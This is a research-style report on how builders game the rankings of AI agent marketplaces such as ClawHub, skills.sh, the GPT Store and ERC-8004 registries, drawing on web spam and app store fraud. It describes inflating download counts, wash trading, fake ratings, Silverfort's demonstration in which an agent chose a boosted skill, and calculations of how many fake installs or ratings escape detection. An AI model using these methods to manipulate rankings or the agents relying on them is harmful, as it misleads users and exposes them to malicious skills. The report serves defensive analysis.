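# Gaming the rankings of agent marketplaces, with lessons from web spam and app store fraud

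## How agent marketplaces decide what to show first

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. Few people write every ability their agent needs, but they can get the rest from an agent marketplace, which is a catalogue, registry or store where third parties publish agents, skills or tools for people or other agents to find and use. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for one kind of task. A builder is the person or company that publishes something on a marketplace, and a listing is its entry there, including its name, description, code and displayed scores.

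Agent marketplaces list far too many skills for anyone to read through. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) reports about 64,000 on ClawHub, 91,000 on skills.sh and 288,000 on LobeHub in May 2026. A searcher looks at the first screenful and an agent may compare only a handful of candidates, so much of what gets used depends on position. Operators set that position using ranking signals, which are measured quantities that move a listing up or down, such as downloads, ratings and how well a description matches a query. Builders who want users therefore have a reason to raise those quantities by whatever means is easiest. Web search engines, app stores and review sites had this problem earlier, and the study of search and ranking when some of the ranked parties try to manipulate the result is called adversarial information retrieval.

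### Four kinds of marketplace

OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, offers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a builder has given special instructions, files and sometimes connections to outside services. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs on all its plans and steering builders towards plugins, which bundle instructions with connected apps, according to its *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*. Digital Matters' *Custom GPT Retirement on December 11* (2026) gives the date as 11 December 2026, though OpenAI warns that exceptions may vary by plan. The store showed the top twelve GPTs in each category. A builder who asked how OpenAI picked them, in the company's forum thread *GPT Store Ranking Methodology*, was told that the method was not public.

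Skill registries have supplied most of the measurable evidence since. Builders upload skills to ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs skills.sh, which lists skills that builders keep in their own GitHub repositories. A skill appears on the site once people install it with Vercel's command-line tool. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* describes the site as "a leaderboard, not a registry".

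MCP registries list MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. The protocol's maintainers launched a preview of the official MCP Registry in September 2025. It holds basic facts about each server, such as who publishes it and where to get it. Ratings and ranking are up to the other catalogues that copy its data.

On-chain agent registries keep their records on a public blockchain. The best-known design is ERC-8004, a standard that was proposed for Ethereum in August 2025 and reached the main network in early 2026. Its contracts store each agent's identity, client feedback and the results of outside checks. Any website can read these records and rank the agents its own way, so no single operator controls the order.

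ClawHub is the easiest of these marketplaces to examine because OpenClaw publishes its code, builders have publicly analyzed its search function, and researchers crawled the full registry in June and July 2026.

### One listing, from upload to feedback

Take the skill behind ClawHub's *search engine* (2026), which a builder uploaded on 4 March 2026.

The first stage is admission. Anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload to ClawHub, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. Automated scanners then check the files, and a release that they hold or block can disappear from the public catalogue while its owner still sees it. Admission therefore depends on account age and the verdicts of the scanners, which often conflict with one another. On skills.sh, nobody uploads anything. A skill enters the system when someone first installs it, so usage affects admission as well as ranking. A Claude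 model then reviews the skill's files, and the site hides any skill the model flags as suspicious from rankings and search.

The next step is retrieval. When someone types a query, the registry has to cut tens of thousands of skills to a short list. ClawHub's software turns the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and compares it with a stored embedding for every skill. *Skill Discovery Optimization*, by a builder who read ClawHub's source code in March 2026, found that the 75 or so closest skills became candidates. The code then dropped any candidate whose name and summary shared no word, even in part, with the query. It also added any skill whose slug, the short name in its web address, matched the query exactly. Each skill's embedding covered up to 12,000 characters of its main file and attached references and scripts, all of which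 the skill's builder writes.

Ranking puts the candidates in order by a score, which gets its own treatment below.

Then a person or an agent chooses a skill. A person searching ClawHub notices the download count first, according to *Hijacking trust* by the security company Silverfort. An agent sees only names and descriptions at first and loads a skill's full instructions when it needs them, so its choice, too, depends on the builder's own words. Popularity can also affect the choice indirectly. One helper skill on ClawHub offers to find and check other skills for the user, and it marks anything with more than 1,000 downloads as "Trusted". ClawHub's own security review of that skill pointed out that the label is based only on download counts and ignores permissions and where the code came from.

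ClawHub keeps two install counts. OpenClaw's *Telemetry* defines them as the number of unique users who have a skill installed now and the number who have ever reported it installed. Only users logged in to the command-line tool report installs, and a folder that hasn't reported for 120 days stops counting towards current installs. The search-engine skill had 844 downloads, 31 all-time installs and 5 current installs. The ratio of 27 downloads to each all-time install is odd but poor evidence of fraud, because the install counts leave out users who are logged out or have turned reporting off.

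Feedback comes last, in the form of stars and comments. The search-engine skill had one star and no comments, which is more feedback than most skills in the registry have.

### The score

To test attacks under realistic conditions, Saha and colleagues wrote down a score modelled on ClawHub's. For a skill $s$ and a query $q$,

$$S(s,q) = S_{\text{lex}}(s,q) + S_{\text{vec}}(s,q) + 0.08\,\log(1+\text{downloads}(s))$$

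The first term is lexical relevance, meaning literal word matches. The second is vector relevance, the closeness of the two embeddings. The third is popularity. Saha and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm, but *Skill Discovery Optimization* identifies it from the source code as the natural log, and that paper's worked values (0.37 for 100 downloads) are correct only with that base.

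The table calculates the popularity term for a new listing, a listing with 579 downloads (the average in Saha and colleagues' random sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills), the search-engine skill, and a popular listing with 20,000 downloads.

| Downloads | Popularity term | Deficit against the 20,000-download rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 579 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 844 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 | 0.00 |

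The last column shows how much higher a skill must score on text relevance to draw level with the popular one. An average skill needs a lead of 0.28, and a brand-new one needs 0.79. The vector score, which measures closeness of meaning, runs from 0 to about 1, so a new skill has almost no chance of making up the whole gap on that score alone unless the popular skill is a very bad match for the query.

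In the March 2026 code, an exact match between the query and a skill's slug added 1.4 points, and an exact match with its display name added another 1.1. Either one outweighs the 0.79. A skill would need about 40 million downloads to earn 1.4 points from downloads alone, and the entire registry had recorded about 62 million by late June.

Outside measurements roughly agree. Wei Zhang, a builder of video-editing skills, queried ClawHub's search repeatedly over two weeks in March 2026. Zhang's *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days* reports that skills with the search phrase in their slug scored above 3.0, while those with brand-name slugs scored no higher than about 2.0.

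Because of the logarithm, the popularity term is worth most at the bottom. The first 579 downloads add 0.51 and the next 19,400 add 0.28. Someone inflating a counter to win searches gets most of the benefit from the first few hundred fakes, and after that would do better to work on the text. (Attacks on the text part of the score do work, even against rivals with a download history.)

Outside search, ClawHub also lets visitors sort the catalogue by downloads, stars or "trending", which ranks skills by installs over the last seven days. A plain sort applies no logarithm, so every extra download counts in full. skills.sh uses only this kind of ranking, and Vercel's *About skills.sh* says it is based on anonymous install counts, deduplicated hourly. skills.sh's *Privacy* explains that each install sends the site the skill's identifier, the agent's name, a rough time and a short fingerprint of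 the connection, which the site uses only to stop one install from being counted many times. Builders there can raise a skill's rank only by raising its install count. Within days of launch, Vercel caught people trying to inflate theirs.

The formula also describes the ranking at only one point in time. According to Zhang's *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm*, ClawHub's developers changed the search code on 22 March 2026 to look for an exact slug match before scanning embeddings. OpenClaw's current documentation, *HTTP API*, still lists the same three ingredients and puts relevance above popularity, but it now describes popularity as "log-scaled and capped" and refers to engagement where an earlier version referred to downloads. It gives neither the weights nor the cap. If the cap is below 20,000 downloads, a newcomer's deficit today is smaller than 0.79.

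### Where the attention goes

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 listings on ClawHub on 22 June 2026, nearly double the 33,399 they reconstructed for 20 March. Almost two thirds of the June listings dated from March and April. By 14 July the total had risen only to 68,096, so the rush of new listings had mostly passed.

Downloads were very uneven. The top 10% of listings received 46.93% of them and the top 1% received 21.36%, while the bottom half shared 18.79%. The median listing had 515 downloads, which adds 0.50 to the score above, so a new skill starts half a point behind a typical one.

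The June figures can't show whether the ranking causes this. Listings near the top collect downloads, and downloads help keep them there, but the figures are one reading of a cumulative counter. A high count could also mean that a skill is better, is older, has a following elsewhere or has an inflated count.

Of the June listings, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had any comment, so a registry could not rank most of them by user opinion. It would have to rely on download counts and the text the builders wrote.

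Xiong and Zhang tested whether a listing's downloads predicted that it would still be in the registry later. In the March data, the listings that stayed had fewer downloads than those that disappeared (an effect of −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1). In June they had more (+0.20). When Xiong and Zhang looked only at listings created by 20 March, the effect was negative again (−0.35). This evidence is limited. Only 1,601 of the 65,175 June listings had disappeared by July, and a skill can disappear because moderators removed it or because its builder lost interest. Still, the effect changes direction with the choice of window, so downloads are an unreliable measure of quality.

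### Optimisation and manipulation

The signals described so far are all proxies. Text relevance stands for what a skill does, downloads for how many people wanted it, and stars for how many were pleased with it. Honest optimisation makes a signal more accurate, as when a builder replaces a vague description with a clear one, while manipulation raises it without the quality to justify it. Xiong and Zhang quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

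OpenClaw sets roughly the same limits. It advises builders to put the words people will search for in the display name, summary and tags, but not to rename a skill just to match one query. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* forbids inflating installs, downloads or stars through automation, fake accounts, paid engagement or builders repeatedly installing their own skills. It also forbids misleading users about what a listing can do, and flooding a category with near-identical skills. Builders may publish large numbers of skills if the skills differ from one another, work as described and have real users.

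Several of Wei Zhang's tactics fall between those two lists. He published 13 video-editing skills, and by the fifth day 12 of them ranked first for some search phrase, without any change to their code. Giving the slug auto-caption to a skill that adds captions automatically is honest, because people who search for that phrase get what they asked for. He also recommended packing every relevant keyword into the display name and treating readability as secondary, after a skill fell out of the top 15 for all its phrases when he cut its name from 70 characters to 30. The keywords were accurate, but he included them for the ranking software, and they made the listing harder to read. He had given his first skills brand names, so he published separate ones with searchable slugs, which starts to look like the near-duplicates OpenClaw forbids. When a change to the search code removed ten of his top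 places overnight, he regained them by republishing the skills with only a new version number. He did this to restore his rankings, but republishing also resets the date ClawHub uses to sort recently updated skills.

Zhang moved a captioning tool from fifth place to first by changing words, without using a fake account or making a false claim. People searching for a captioning tool still got one, but its rank didn't show whether it was better than the tool in fifth. OpenClaw's enforcement allows for such cases by treating a statistical sign of abuse as a reason for staff to look at a listing, not as proof.

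## Inflated download and usage counts

Zhang achieved his ClawHub rankings with words alone. Inflating the download count is more direct, and two experiments in early 2026 showed that an outsider could do it in minutes.

### The ClawHub experiments

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, uploaded a skill called "What Would Elon Do" to ClawHub, then called ClawdHub. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill promised to help people think like Elon Musk and, when they used it, showed a message that they had been harmlessly hacked. O'Reilly wrote a script that raised its download count by 4,000. He told The Stack, a technology news site, that the counter had no rate limit and did not check for repeated downloads by the same person. The skill went to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven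 countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

At about the same time, criminals were inflating download counts and ratings on ClawHub so that their malicious skills appeared above legitimate ones. On 1 February the company Koi Security disclosed the campaign, ClawHavoc, whose skills stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. By 5 February another security company, Antiy, had traced at least 1,184 of these skills to twelve publisher accounts, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The attackers also chose names that resembled those of popular skills, so the inflated counts were probably only part of the reason people installed them.

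By March, ClawHub blocked any address or user that sent too many requests, and it counted at most one download of a skill per hour from each. Silverfort read the registry's public code and found that these checks covered only the ordinary download route. The function that raised the counter was meant only for the server's own use, but a programming mistake let outsiders call it, and it ran none of the checks. Silverfort requested more than 20,000 downloads for a demonstration skill that offered to manage Outlook email and meetings, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over six days, Silverfort logged about 3,900 runs of the skill in more than 50 cities, including some at public companies. The number of people affected was probably smaller, since one person could run the skill several times.

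Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent ran a search, received names, summaries and scores, and picked Silverfort's skill, saying it had the highest score. One demonstration can't show how often agents would do this, but it is fairly clear how the fake downloads influenced the choice, because downloads count toward the score.

Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's team fixed it in under 24 hours. The fix puts all downloads back under the hourly limit, so a single address can add at most 24 a day to a skill. At that rate, it would need about three weeks to reach 515, the median listing's total in June. Three hundred addresses could do it in two hours without breaking the limit. Rate limits therefore stop one person with a script but do much less against Sybil accounts, which one party controls in large numbers and presents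 as independent.

### Chats in the GPT Store

The GPT Store showed how many chats each custom GPT had hosted, and builders accused rivals of inflating that number. In *Spamming new chats to boost ranking*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a builder with 130 GPTs described competitors that appeared suddenly and reached between 1,000 and 10,000 chats in a day with about 20 reviews. He said one had gone from 5,000 chats to 25,000 in two weeks while gaining 50 reviews. In his experience, real growth on that scale brought at least ten times as many reviews. Others in the thread blamed scripts that opened new chats all day.

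These are accusations by competitors, and as one contributor pointed out, a catchier title or better marketing could also explain the growth. Another builder proposed counting users instead of chats, so that each extra unit would cost a spammer a 20-dollar monthly subscription. He also admitted that his own team probably added 10 to 50 chats a day to its GPT by using and testing it. Chat counts can therefore be inflated even when everyone is honest. The first builder later wrote that a change to OpenAI's search algorithm had mostly solved the problem, and that the company had never replied to him.

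### Wash trading in agent payments

Sellers can fake payments by wash trading, which means paying themselves, directly or through linked accounts, to create the appearance of trade. Payments look harder to fake than downloads because someone has to spend money, but a wash trader gets that money back.

Agoragentic, a small marketplace where agents buy services from one another, published a detailed account of a case on 2 March 2026, two days after it opened. A new seller listed 15 services at the minimum price of one cent. Thirty buyer accounts then called only those services, 6,039 times in under four hours. The site had recorded just 6,281 calls in total. The seller passed the 100 successful calls needed for an "Audited" label. Because the marketplace kept 5% of each payment, the scheme cost the operator about 3 dollars in fees, plus a 5-dollar bond that the site later confiscated.

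An AI reviewer had approved all 15 listings, reasonably, because the services worked. The fraud was in the later traffic. Agoragentic had written five fraud detectors, including one for clusters of linked accounts, but had not scheduled them to run. Eight of the buyer accounts had appeared within 34 seconds, which the cluster detector should have caught on its first scan. After the incident, the site began running the detectors every five minutes, counting only successful calls and leaving banned accounts out of its public figures. Counting only successful calls would not have helped much here, because nearly all the fake calls succeeded, and the site can leave out a banned account only after someone has caught it.

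The same practice exists on a far larger scale in x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web. A server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's program signs an authorisation for that amount in a stablecoin, a token pegged to the dollar. A third party called a facilitator then records the payment on a blockchain and usually covers the network fee, or gas. Public indices such as x402scan rank services by the number of payments they have completed.

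Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, collected 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built by the company Coinbase, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments were worth 44.1 million dollars. Ling and colleagues traced where each paying wallet got its money and where each recipient sent it, then sorted the payments into three groups:

- **Fictitious, 21.20%.** The payer and the recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated in a group of wallets and never left it. Three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 account for most of this. All three stopped within the same two seconds.
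- **Internal, 63.78%.** The payer and the recipient belonged to a cluster linked by a common funder or by matching patterns in their addresses, but some money did leave. Ling and colleagues do not call these payments fake, because a company that holds wallets for many customers' agents could produce the same pattern.
- **Unattributed, 15.02%.** The money reached someone outside any cluster they could identify, who may or may not be independent.

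One cluster in the internal group produced a large count for little money. A funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, and 98.34% of the $415,765 received went straight back to the funder. The operator lost $6,917, about a fiftieth of a cent per payment, and facilitators paid the gas. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost $355,583 in gas, and a second estimate with finer sampling came to $142,996. The daily count began its largest sustained fall when the dominant facilitator started charging a fee per payment on 1 January 2026. Some of the fleets also shut down that month, so the fee may not explain all of the fall.

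Other estimates of the artificial share vary widely because they count different things. Artemis, a blockchain data company, labels payments as real or "gamed" using rules it keeps private so that manipulators can't work around them. One report from the research firm Four Pillars gives the Artemis average for the winter of 2025–26, and another puts the share much lower by early 2026. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, started from the $52.7 million settled on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

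Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) separated tiny payments made by software from large transfers that use the same payment method, and found that two repeating relationships accounted for most of the tiny payments.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Pillars, from Artemis | 9 Nov 2025 to 7 Feb 2026 | Payments marked as gamed | 63.94% on average, 90.21% on the worst day |
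| Four Pillars, from Artemis | Early 2026 | Payments marked as gamed | 20% range, down from about 90% |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 Sep 2025 to 23 Jun 2026 | Provably fictitious payments | 21.20% of payments, 54.08% of value |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 Sep 2025 to 23 Jun 2026 | Fictitious and internal payments | 84.98% of payments, 70.90% of value |
| Hodge | May 2025 to Sep 2026 | Value that fails the three screens | About half of value |
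| Bitquery | August 2026 | Payments in two repeating loops | 83% of agent payments |

The November campaign raises any average that includes it. Whether internal payments count as artificial changes the result by more than 60 percentage points, and counting dollars instead of payments changes it again. Of these figures, 21.20% is the safest to quote as a minimum. Bitquery's 83% measures concentration, and a loop of that kind could come from one very busy customer.

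Four Pillars ran into this problem on Polygon, another blockchain. In a sample of 2.1 million x402 payments from the second half of January 2026, 30 new wallets had made 91.8%. Nearly every payment was for exactly one cent and went to one address, which belonged to a platform that sells data to agents. Each wallet made about 3,800 payments a day, and all of them slowed sharply on 1 February. Artemis's rules appear to have classified most of this traffic as real. Four Pillars could not tell whether the traffic was a large test by real agents or inflated. The address was still receiving payments in August, when Bitquery recorded 5.7 million one-cent payments to it.

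### Paid installs in app stores

App stores had a problem with bought popularity long before agent marketplaces did. In an incentivised install campaign, a developer pays a platform to advertise an offer, such as "install and open this app", inside other apps, whose users earn small rewards for completing it. The installs come from real people on real phones. Apple bans the practice. At the time of the study below, Google discouraged it but allowed it as long as developers did not use it to manipulate the store's metrics.

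For *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store*, Farooqi, Feal and colleagues (2020) published a simple voice-memo app and ordered 500 installs from each of three platforms. They received 1,679, and two of the platforms delivered everything within two hours. The app's public install count rose from 0 to over 1,000, and Google did not remove the installs. On one platform, 45% of the installs sent back no data, probably because the user never opened the app. A day after installing, only seven people across all three platforms pressed the record button.

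Researchers monitored seven platforms that pay people to install apps from March to June 2019 and recorded 2,126 offers for 922 apps. Offers that asked only for an install paid users 6 cents on average, while acquiring an ordinary user through advertising typically cost $1.22. Offers that also asked for activity, like reaching level 10 of a game, paid 52 cents. Developers had a good reason to pay more for activity, since Google's top charts took into account how people used an app. On platforms that vetted their customers, where most offers asked for activity, 7.5% of apps entered a top chart during their campaign, compared with 3.1% of a comparison group over a similar period. On unvetted platforms, which mostly sold plain installs, the figure was 2.5%, about the same as in the comparison group. One game entered the top-grossing chart a few days after it began paying people to make in-app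 purchases.

This is a correlation, and the apps on vetted platforms were older and more popular, so they may have been running other advertising at the same time. The evidence on enforcement is firmer. Farooqi and colleagues found falls in install counts, which would suggest that Google had removed bought installs, for 2% of apps on the unvetted platforms and none on the vetted ones. They also wrote to the developers of 136 popular apps. Three replied, and all three said they had not known about the campaigns. One had hired marketing companies to find ordinary users. A store that punishes every listing with bought installs would sometimes punish a developer whom a contractor had cheated.

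Hernandez, Recabarren and colleagues, in *RacketStore*, published in 2021, studied the people who do this work. They persuaded paid promoters and ordinary users to install an app that recorded which accounts were on a phone, which apps its owner installed and which app was on screen. Their data cover 943 installs on 803 devices. The project's poster, *SaTC CORE Small Deconstructing and Neutralizing Search Rank Fraud*, gives the averages: 28.87 accounts for each promoter against 2.87 for a regular user, and 208.91 reviews against 1.91. Promoters also used the apps they promoted differently from their personal ones. (Their reviews belong with the next section.)

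A store that can track how a phone behaves after an install has much better evidence of whether its counts are genuine than one that records only downloads. Google could in principle collect that evidence on Android. A skill registry gets little data about what happens on the user's machine, and many users would not want it to get more.

### How lockstep detection works

Sybil accounts are expensive to build up, so their owner reuses the same group on one target after another, and the accounts act on each target at nearly the same time. Researchers call this lockstep behaviour, and the best-known method for finding it is CopyCatch, which Facebook ran against fake "Likes" on its Pages. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) starts from a table with one row for each account, one column for each target, and the time of the action in each cell. It treats a group as suspicious if at least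 $n$ accounts all acted on the same $m$ or more targets, with the actions on each target falling within a time window of fixed length. Each target has its own window, so the windows can be months apart.

Suppose a skill registry sets the thresholds at three accounts and three skills, with a window two hours wide. Five accounts install skills during one week:

| Account | Skill X | Skill Y | Skill Z |
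|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mon 09:00 | Wed 14:10 | Fri 20:05 |
| B | Mon 09:20 | Wed 14:40 | Fri 20:30 |
| C | Mon 10:10 | Wed 15:05 | Fri 21:15 |
| D | Mon 09:30 | Tue 11:00 | none |
| E | Thu 16:00 | Wed 14:30 | Fri 08:00 |

The search starts from one randomly chosen install, say B's install of skill X on Monday at 09:20. Accounts A, B, C and D all installed X within an hour of that time. The algorithm then looks for other skills these accounts have in common. A, B and C installed Y within an hour of one another on Wednesday, and Z within 70 minutes on Friday. D drops out, and E installed Y at the right time but its other installs don't match. That leaves three accounts and three skills, which meets both thresholds, so the registry flags A, B and C. Each account looks normal by itself, since three installs a week is not unusual.

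The real algorithm repeats these steps until nothing changes, shifting each window to capture the most accounts and swapping in targets that fit the group better. It runs from thousands of random starting points at once. It also includes accounts that match on most but not all of the targets, because otherwise an attacker could avoid detection by having each account skip one target.

Beutel and colleagues worked out what this costs an attacker who controls $N$ accounts and wants to boost $M$ targets. The obvious plan is to use every account on each target in turn. All $N$ accounts can safely act on the first $m-1$ targets, because the detector needs $m$ targets before it can call a group suspicious. From then on, only $n-1$ accounts can act on each new target within one window. The total is

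$$(m-1)N + (n-1)(M-m+1).$$

The example of 20 accounts, 5 targets and a one-week window does not use Facebook's real settings. With those settings, an attacker with 1,000 accounts and, say, 50 skills to promote gets $4 \times 1{,}000 + 19 \times 46 = 4{,}874$ installs in the first week, compared with 50,000 on an unwatched registry. After that, each skill has to get fewer than 20 installs a week, or about three a day. Waiting doesn't reset the limit, because each skill has its own window. Unlike ClawHub's hourly limit, which slows down one address, this method slows down the whole group.

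However, the formula covers only that one plan. An attacker who gave each account its own mix of targets could place more than 4,874 installs without triggering the detector. Finding the most installs that any plan could place undetected is a version of a math problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951. The problem had no general solution in 2013, and the best known upper limit was too loose to be useful at realistic sizes.

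A new skill in a quiet category also needs far less than this. Four skills with 1,000 fake installs each stay under the example's thresholds, and each would be well above ClawHub's median. Lockstep detection is best at catching people who sell installs to many customers, because they have to reuse accounts, and is poor at catching a builder promoting one skill.

Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had flagged in February 2013 and found deceit behind every one. Malicious browser extensions were responsible for 13 of them and fake accounts for only 5, so most of the flagged groups involved real people whose accounts or browsers someone else had taken over. Finding no errors in 22 groups is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 13%, and it doesn't show how many attacks CopyCatch missed. To measure that, Beutel and colleagues planted 20 attacks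 in artificial data. One run found nearly all the members of large attacks but had trouble with attacks that only just met the thresholds.

*Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) makes the same criticism of CopyCatch. A group cannot hide from the method by adding activity on innocent targets, but sensible thresholds are hard to choose, and an attack that stays below them escapes. The idea also applies to downloads. *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* (2016) describes a lockstep detector for campaigns that silently install unwanted software. It found 470 groups in 7.56 seconds, while a reimplementation of CopyCatch took about ten minutes to find 139 of them, though the reimplementation ran on one machine and not in the parallel form that Facebook used.

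### When the honest users are agents

Lockstep detection assumes that independent people rarely do the same things at the same time, but agents do so constantly. A company that sets up 200 agents from one template in one morning, each with the same five skills, exceeds the example thresholds, with ten times the required number of accounts, even though no one is cheating. Facebook's staff checked groups of people clicking a Like button, so their result of 22 out of 22 is weak evidence of how many honest fleets a skill registry would flag.

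Ling and colleagues concluded that most of the usual signs of fraud fail for agent payments, because real agents show them too. Real agents are automated and busy, and they pay identical tiny amounts because sellers charge a fixed price per request. One company often funds thousands of agent wallets from a single account. The sign they trust most is whether the money ends up with someone outside the payer's control. A real customer's payment stays with the seller, while a wash trader has to get the money back to use it again.

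Timing still helps a little in identifying fake payers. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each payer's activity varied over the day, on a scale where 0 means a constant rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for payers of services in the public catalogue and 0.08 for the provably fake payers, which suggests that people with a daily routine are behind much of the real traffic. However, an agent on a fixed schedule would look like the fakes. The fake payers were also more persistent. Only 2% were active on just a single day, against 73% of all payers, because someone had set up the fakes to run for months.

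Ling and colleagues also trained classifiers on human judgments of which payers looked fake, and these flagged 87.82% of the 457,400 payers in the unattributed group. They treat this as only a rough estimate, because the people who supplied the judgments may have labeled ordinary agents as fake for behaving like machines.

The tests disagree about one wallet in Bitquery's data. Starting in mid-July 2026, it paid a single address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three payments a second, at 183,820 different prices. Hodge assumes that a real agent explores several services and so pays varying prices, and by that measure the wallet looks like an agent. His earlier screen for bulk flows from one payer would exclude it. The recipient has spent almost nothing, so the money has not returned to the payer, and Ling and colleagues' method would leave the payments unattributed unless the two wallets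 share a funder. The payer could be a very large customer, or someone faking usage who has not yet taken the money back.

Downloads of free skills leave even less evidence of fraud, because there are no payments to trace. App stores responded to cheap installs by giving weight to what people did after installing, and fraudsters then had to pay about nine times as much for each user. The extra money paid for people's time. An agent can open a skill, run it and return the next day for only the cost of computing, so ranking by continued use would probably not give a registry the same protection.

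Counting owners, along the lines of the GPT Store builder's proposal, looks more promising. If 200 agents in one company counted as a single user, neither an honest fleet nor a fake one would gain from its size. The registry would have to establish who owns each agent. ClawHub comes closest to this by counting installs by unique users, but a manipulator with several hundred accounts still registers as several hundred users.

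## Fake ratings and reviews

A registry that can't tell whether 200 agents belong to one customer also can't tell whether their ratings all come from one customer. Ratings are easier to fake than payments because no money has to change hands, and a manipulator can use them to raise his own score or lower a rival's. On-chain registries are the best place to measure how common fake ratings are, since anyone can read every rating and trace the wallet that sent it.

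### The ERC-8004 reputation registry

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating under ERC-8004 on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records, about four fifths of them on Base.

Each record holds the agent's identifier, the client's wallet address, a number, and up to two free-text tags that describe what the number measures. The client can also link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment. The contract accepts any number between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸. It stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating the agent but doesn't otherwise restrict who can submit ratings, so an owner can send a little money to a new wallet and rate the agent from there.

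The contract calculates scores on request instead of storing them. The calling program supplies a list of clients, and optionally a tag, and the contract returns the plain average of those clients' ratings. The standard requires the list because Sybil accounts could too easily distort an average over all clients. Its designers expected others to build services that identify trustworthy reviewers, but those services did not exist by May.

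The averages also mix units. On Base, 764 records had values above 100, and 730 of those were revenue figures. On Ethereum, the 19 records tagged "review" had a median of 4 and an upper quartile of 86, so some clients evidently rated out of five and others out of 100.

### What one rating can do to an average

Suppose an agent has $n$ ratings with mean $m$, and someone wants to move the mean to $\tau$ with a single extra rating $x$. The new mean is $(nm + x)/(n+1)$, so the rating needed is

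$$x = (n+1)\tau - nm.$$

An agent with ratings of 40, 50, 55, 60, 60, 60, 65, 65, 70 and 75 has a mean of 60. One client can raise that mean to 90 by submitting a rating of $11 \times 90 - 10 \times 60 = 390$, which the contract will accept. Agents with long records are vulnerable too. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero.

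Capping ratings at 100 stops this particular attack. The attacker then has to submit several ratings of 100, and the number is

$$k = \left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau - m}{100 - \tau} \right\rceil,$$

which comes to 30 for this agent. The table compares a few ways of combining the same ten ratings. The last row assumes that the registry treats all wallets with the same source of money as one voter.

| Rule | Score after one rating of 390 | Ratings of 100 needed to reach 90 |
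|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 90.0 | 30 |
| Mean, ratings capped at 100 | 63.6 | 30 |
| Median | 60.0 | 11 |
| Capped mean, one vote per funder | 63.6 | 30, from 30 different funders |

The extreme rating has no effect on the median, but a large group of fake ratings can overwhelm it sooner than the capped mean. Once the fakes outnumber the ten honest ratings, the median jumps to 100. With a target of 70, the order reverses, and the attacker needs four ratings against the capped mean and seven against the median. Neither rule is better in general, and both fail against an attacker with enough wallets. Only the rule in the last row makes extra wallets useless, and it depends on knowing who funds whom.

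Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. The average was 2.0 on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base. Among ratings that appear to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each chain needed one more rating of 100 to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. A rating costs only the network fee, typically 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received only 70 cents in payments, but that is 259 times the cost of the attack.

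Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each tag, a median or trimmed mean, and a limit on how much any one reviewer can contribute (one client on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times). They have not built or tested the combination.

### Who wrote the ratings

One method for finding Sybil reviewers checks where each reviewer's wallet got its first money. If two wallets had the same first funder, on one chain or across several, the method flags both. It excludes funders that are smart contracts, since these often belong to shared infrastructure.

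| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared funder is evidence of coordination but weaker evidence of fraud, since honest fleets have one too. The method could even link strangers if an exchange pays their withdrawals from a single ordinary wallet. The study gives no false positive rate. The method can also miss fraud, because a careful operator could fund each wallet from a different source.

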